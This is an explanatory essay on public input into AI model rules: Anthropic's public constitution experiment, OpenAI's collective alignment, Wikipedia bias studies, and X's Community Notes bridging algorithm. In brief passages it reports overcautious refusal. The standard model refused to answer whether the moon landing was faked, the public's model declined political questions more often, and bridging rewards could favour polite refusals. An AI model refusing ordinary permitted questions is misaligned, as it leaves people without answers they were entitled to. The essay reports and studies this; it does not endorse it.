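In a token vote, people with more tokens have more power. A developer can count people instead of tokens, by asking a sample of the public to write a model's rules or by accepting only what people on opposing sides approve. Anthropic combined the two approaches in an experiment that comes closer than any other to testing whether public control makes a model more impartial. Wikipedia and X's Community Notes have long records of how volunteers handle contested subjects, though neither was set up to govern AI models.

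### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, which is a list of principles. An AI model uses these principles to compare answers, in place of some human raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, let members of the public write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the resulting model.

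A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. The team couldn't balance the sample by race because it relied on the company's demographic categories. It also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping up with current events, 275 statements remained.

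The team didn't choose among them by a simple majority. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one almost twice as large as the other. The team then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of the two groups that agree:

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose group A contains 65% of participants and group B 35%. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 100% of group A and 60% of group B agree with another statement, overall support is still 86%, but the score is 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. The team's cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would be included.

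This is a bridging rule, which rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the larger group couldn't get a statement in by itself. But a principle that mattered a great deal to 20% of people had no chance if everyone else was indifferent to it.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the team kept the highest-scoring public statements until it had 95 as well. It then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

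Anthropic and its partner therefore had a lot of influence over the sample, the opening statements, the moderation and the wording. They don't seem to have used it to reproduce the company's views, since only about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on accessibility for disabled people and on impartiality. One of its principles is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic".

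### How the public's model compared

The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. This isolates the effect of the constitution much better than comparing an open and a closed model from different companies.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
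|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Resemblance to American political groups (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

The public's principles barely reduced the model's ability. Human raters also found the two models about equally helpful. They differed by 22 Elo points on a separate score, so one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better, but the difference is small either way.

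The most favourable result is for social bias, which was measured with BBQ. Each BBQ question comes with a short text that doesn't contain enough information to answer it, and the test is whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, a text might mention an old man and a young man in a shop, followed by the question of which one couldn't use the payment app. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues show the size of these differences only in a chart.

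If the two models were equally biased and the nine results were independent, the public's model would have a 1 in 512 chance of appearing less biased in all nine. But the results probably aren't independent. The correct answer to these questions is that the text doesn't say, so a model that is generally less likely to give a definite answer would look less biased in every category.

The public's model resembled every political group slightly less than the standard model did, and Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on political questions. Public rule-writing made the model less prone to stereotypes, but it didn't measurably shift the model toward conservatives or liberals.

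The model was more forthcoming when a controversial question had a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, but it comes from one pair of models and one country. The team didn't test paired political requests, which would have been the best measure of even-handedness. They also didn't directly measure how closely each model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

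The experiment also can't separate the effect of who wrote the rules from the effect of their content, since Anthropic could have chosen the same principles itself.

Huang and colleagues don't report that Anthropic released the public's model. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic therefore included one of the public's concerns in a commercial model, but apparently didn't adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

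### What OpenAI did with public input

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge example answers rather than write principles. The participants lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States, and all could read English. Everyone ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

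An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness and objectivity, but disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So people can support objectivity in general and still disagree with OpenAI about particular political answers. The 80% figure may also be too high, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences.

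Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company said it was less likely to change its highest-level rules, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

The project changed the rules for OpenAI's products, while Anthropic's paper doesn't report that its experiment led to a similar change. But OpenAI didn't publish a test of whether its models behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

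### Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica

Both companies consulted people once and then wrote the final text themselves. Wikipedia's volunteers write the articles and many of the rules, and they can keep revising both. Their neutrality policy requires articles to represent significant views from reliable sources fairly and in proportion.

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared political bias in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, which relies on experts and professional editors. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from June 2012 and counted phrases typical of one party, such as "death tax", which Republicans prefer to "estate tax". An article's slant was the degree to which it used one party's phrases more than the other's, and its bias was how far that slant was from neutral in either direction.

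Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, and Wikipedia leaned further. Its articles were also more biased on average. The difference in slant was not statistically significant in 19 of 23 subject categories. In the other four, Wikipedia leaned more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

Much of the difference came from article length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, so Wikipedia had more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. Bias per word is probably the better measure of one-sidedness, since ten partisan phrases stand out less in a long article than in a short one.

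Articles with more revisions tended to be more neutral. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, and doubling an article's length with a rise of about 0.02. By this estimate, an article that doubled in length would need four times as many revisions to keep the same bias score. The most heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's, but the average article was not, even after 1,924 revisions.

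These figures are correlations, and articles that attract thousands of edits differ from obscure ones in other ways. The results still suggest that an open crowd can match experts on contested subjects if enough people work on the same text. They also show that this takes a lot of editing, which most articles will never get.

### Politically mixed editing teams

Disagreement among editors may matter more than their number. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text that person had added to articles about American conservatism and liberalism. They counted a team as polarized if these estimates varied widely among its members.

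A program that grades the quality of Wikipedia articles from "stub" to "featured article" gave higher grades to articles by more polarized teams. On political subjects, a one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19, but teams usually differ by far less than one unit. The spread across all editors of political articles was only 0.04 on the polarization scale, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12%.

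The discussion pages suggest why mixed teams did better. These teams argued more but with less hostility, concentrated on fewer topics, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. The balance between the sides seems to have mattered. Editors told Shi and colleagues that when one person challenged an article controlled by a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter and often ended in a ban.

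Editing a Wikipedia article differs from averaging votes because an editor can object to a particular sentence and propose a better one, while raters can only mark down an answer they dislike. Wikipedia also has a single article on each subject, so people who disagree can't keep separate versions.

The study measures quality, not neutrality. Because people chose which articles to edit, those willing to work with opponents may be better editors to begin with. The estimates of editors' politics are also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with party identification among the 28 Americans in the comparison.

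Other language editions of Wikipedia give some support to the idea that disagreement among editors protects against capture. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for years and gave it a far-right slant. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with the Serbian edition and treats the political divisions among Serbian editors as one of that edition's strengths. The Croatian edition was also open to everyone in principle, so open editing alone didn't prevent capture.

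### Recent disputes over Wikipedia's neutrality

Critics argue that the English edition has also been captured, though to a lesser degree. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to judge whether Wikipedia's text about 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of people and organizations, was positive, neutral or negative. It found that right-leaning names appeared in more negative contexts than left-leaning ones, but found no such difference for British members of parliament.

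Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps*, a review for a newsletter by Wikipedia's volunteers, takes the result seriously but disputes what it proves. Equal sentiment is a fair standard only if the people on both sides have done equally well or badly and reliable sources cover them equally favourably. Most of the names were American, although Wikipedia is an international project. The report also doesn't check GPT-3.5's judgements against those of human experts. Scores can also differ widely between individuals on the same side. Of all the Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average score and Scott Morrison was about tied for the most positive, although both were conservative prime ministers of Australia.

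Neither side has a neutral measure to rely on. If Wikipedia's sources lean one way, an article can follow the site's policy perfectly and still be slanted. Counting words in existing articles can also miss slant. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) points out that every article can be balanced while the collection covers only one side's scandals. The paper recommends sentiment analysis only in tightly controlled comparisons.

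Guidance on how to study neutrality is itself controversial. UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025) criticizes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, for researching its own neutrality. The foundation had set up a working group to standardize neutrality policies across 342 language editions. Common rules could help an edition that a small group has taken over, but they would also move some authority from local volunteers to the centre.

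In June 2026, Wikipedia editors indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, the site's co-founder and one of its harshest critics. Bandler (2026) reports in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that they said he had recruited outsiders to support a proposal against bias, which he denies. In *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I’m Banned for Life*, Sanger (2026) writes that ideologues have taken over the site. The ban is weak evidence of how slanted the articles are. Wikipedia has reason to stop people from recruiting allies to win an argument, but the same rule lets established editors decide which newcomers' views count.

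Elon Musk's company xAI uses a language model instead of a crowd of editors to write Grokipedia, an encyclopedia it presents as less biased than Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how conservative the writer of each politician's biography seemed. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republican politicians and 53% of Democrats.

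On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies. The effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, so Grokipedia didn't simply favour Republicans. It seems to describe politicians more in the language of their own supporters, which Wikipedia's opposing editors would probably remove. However, the classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views.

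The comparison also doesn't isolate the crowd's effect, because the two sites differ in length, sources and ownership. It doesn't establish that Wikipedia is politically centrist either. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), two earlier studies found mostly left-leaning framing on both sites, with Grokipedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Wikipedia depends on opponents showing up to argue. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead uses an algorithm to find agreement between opponents. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

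Nobody tells the system what raters believe. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept i_u is how generous the rater is. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n are positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

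The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so people who rate notes alike get similar factors. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a note that only one side likes gets a large factor and a small intercept, while a note that both sides like gets a small factor and a large intercept. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the original system, set the threshold for showing a note at an intercept of 0.40. X still uses this threshold, along with other conditions, including a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

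Suppose raters fall into two camps, with factors of +1 and −1, all raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.4. A hundred people rate each of two notes as helpful or not.

| Note | Approval in camp +1 | Approval in camp −1 | Total approval | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

For note B, the formula has to produce an average rating of 1.0 in one camp and 0.2 in the other:

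0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1.0

0.4 + i_n − f_n = 0.2

Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.20, and subtracting them gives a factor of 0.40. X would show note A but not note B, even though B has more supporters, because the support of ninety people from one camp doesn't make up for the other camp's opposition.

The real system pulls every intercept towards zero until enough people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. After *k* ratings, note A's intercept would be about 0.5 × k / (k + 9), which is 0.34 after 20 ratings and reaches 0.40 after 36.

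Anyone can check these calculations, because X publishes the code and the ratings. The rule also names no people or parties, as Buterin's principle of credible neutrality requires. But it fails May's condition of anonymity, because the result can change if raters from different camps swap their ratings of a note. Taking account of who gave each rating is how the rule keeps the larger camp from winning automatically.

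The system also fails May's condition that extra support must never hurt an option. Suppose it predicts that a generous rater from a note's own camp would give the note 0.8 even if the note had no special merit. If that person rates the note 1, the rating is only 0.2 above the prediction. Laprevotte shows that near the threshold, a rating less than 0.40 above the prediction lowers the note's intercept. A supporter can therefore keep a note from appearing by rating it helpful.

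### Accurate notes that few people see

The notes that X shows seem good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

But X shows only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Among posts with at least one proposed note, 91% never display any. Meta, which adopted X's method in 2025, has published 6% of its proposed notes. Meta concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

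Disagreement explains only part of why notes go unpublished. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement except the intercept threshold. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had, but 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, this rule reproduced about three-quarters of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. In X's data, a sample of Community Notes raters judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. X could probably publish more notes without lowering their quality, although raters' approval isn't the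 same as accuracy.

The number of raters also matters for smaller languages. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X published 7.76% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raised the Greek figure to 11.68%. Of the languages compared, only Hindi remained below the overall rate. The formula doesn't seem to discriminate against most small languages, but it needs raters from both camps, and a small community may not have enough.

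### What bridging lets through and leaves out

Adding more raters wouldn't get a true but divisive note shown. Suppose an accurate note about an election gets an average rating of 1.0 in one camp and 0.3 in the other. With μ at 0.4, its intercept is 0.25, so X doesn't show it. The formula gives the same result whether the second camp is rejecting a slanted note or an unwelcome fact. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries in which, around elections, Community Notes left too much polarizing content without notes.

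Bridging can offset the differences between left and right even when one camp is much larger, but, like averaging, it can't remove a bias they share. If both camps believe something false about a foreign country, a note that repeats it can get a high intercept.

The outcome also depends on which disagreements the formula can represent. X places each person and each note on a single scale, which mostly separates left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a two-scale version of the model to 212.9 million ratings. The second scale was largely independent of the first and improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

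They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left-wing from right-wing raters. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note that quotes a public health agency might fall into the second group, because people on both the left and the right who trust the agency would support it and those who don't would oppose it. The one-scale system records such a note as not very helpful and loses track of who supported it.

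Adding the second scale alone would not get these notes published, because their intercepts were low in both versions. Some of the notes may be less helpful. It is a political choice whether to require agreement only between left and right, or also between people who trust institutions and people who don't. Requiring agreement across more divisions would protect more minorities but also give more groups a veto.

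People can also manipulate bridging by pretending to belong to the other side. For example, an account can build a record of rating like a conservative and then support liberal notes. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. As with other volunteer ratings, a small minority of people also supplies most of the data.

### Bridging in model training

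The same rule could help with the vote in which the majority's one-sided essay beat the other side's essay and a balanced summary. Suppose the 60 people in one camp and the 40 in the other score each answer from 0 to 1 instead of choosing between pairs.

| Answer | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Average over people | Average over camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's essay | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
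| Minority's essay | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Two-sided summary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Giving each camp equal weight, instead of each person, changes the winner from the majority's essay to the summary. A reward model that learned to score answers this way would steer a language model towards ones that both sides can accept. In this example, that is the most promising way to get more even-handed answers from people who aren't even-handed themselves.

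But it could also teach a model to say very little. A polite refusal would beat the summary if both camps scored it at 0.65. Bridging selected the principles in the public's constitution, and the model trained on that constitution declined political questions more often. Raters in the PRISM study disliked refusals, so this may not always happen, but a developer would have to check.

Anthropic's constitution is the only clear trial of bridging in language-model training so far, and it applied bridging to principles, not to answers. Since July 2025, X has let people submit AI-written notes to Community Notes, which users rate in the usual way. Laprevotte describes a system that combines several proposed notes into one and uses a trained model to predict how helpful people will find it. Both systems use ratings to select text written by language models, but nobody has reported using those ratings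 to retrain a general chatbot.

Such an experiment looks feasible with the Community Alignment dataset, which contains about 65 comparisons per person, with many requests shared between raters. That may be enough to estimate raters' positions and to train one model on majority preferences and another on agreement between opposing groups. Researchers could then give both models the same paired political requests. Before training, they would have to choose which groups to treat as opposing. The American left–right scale would be a poor default because the raters come from five countries.
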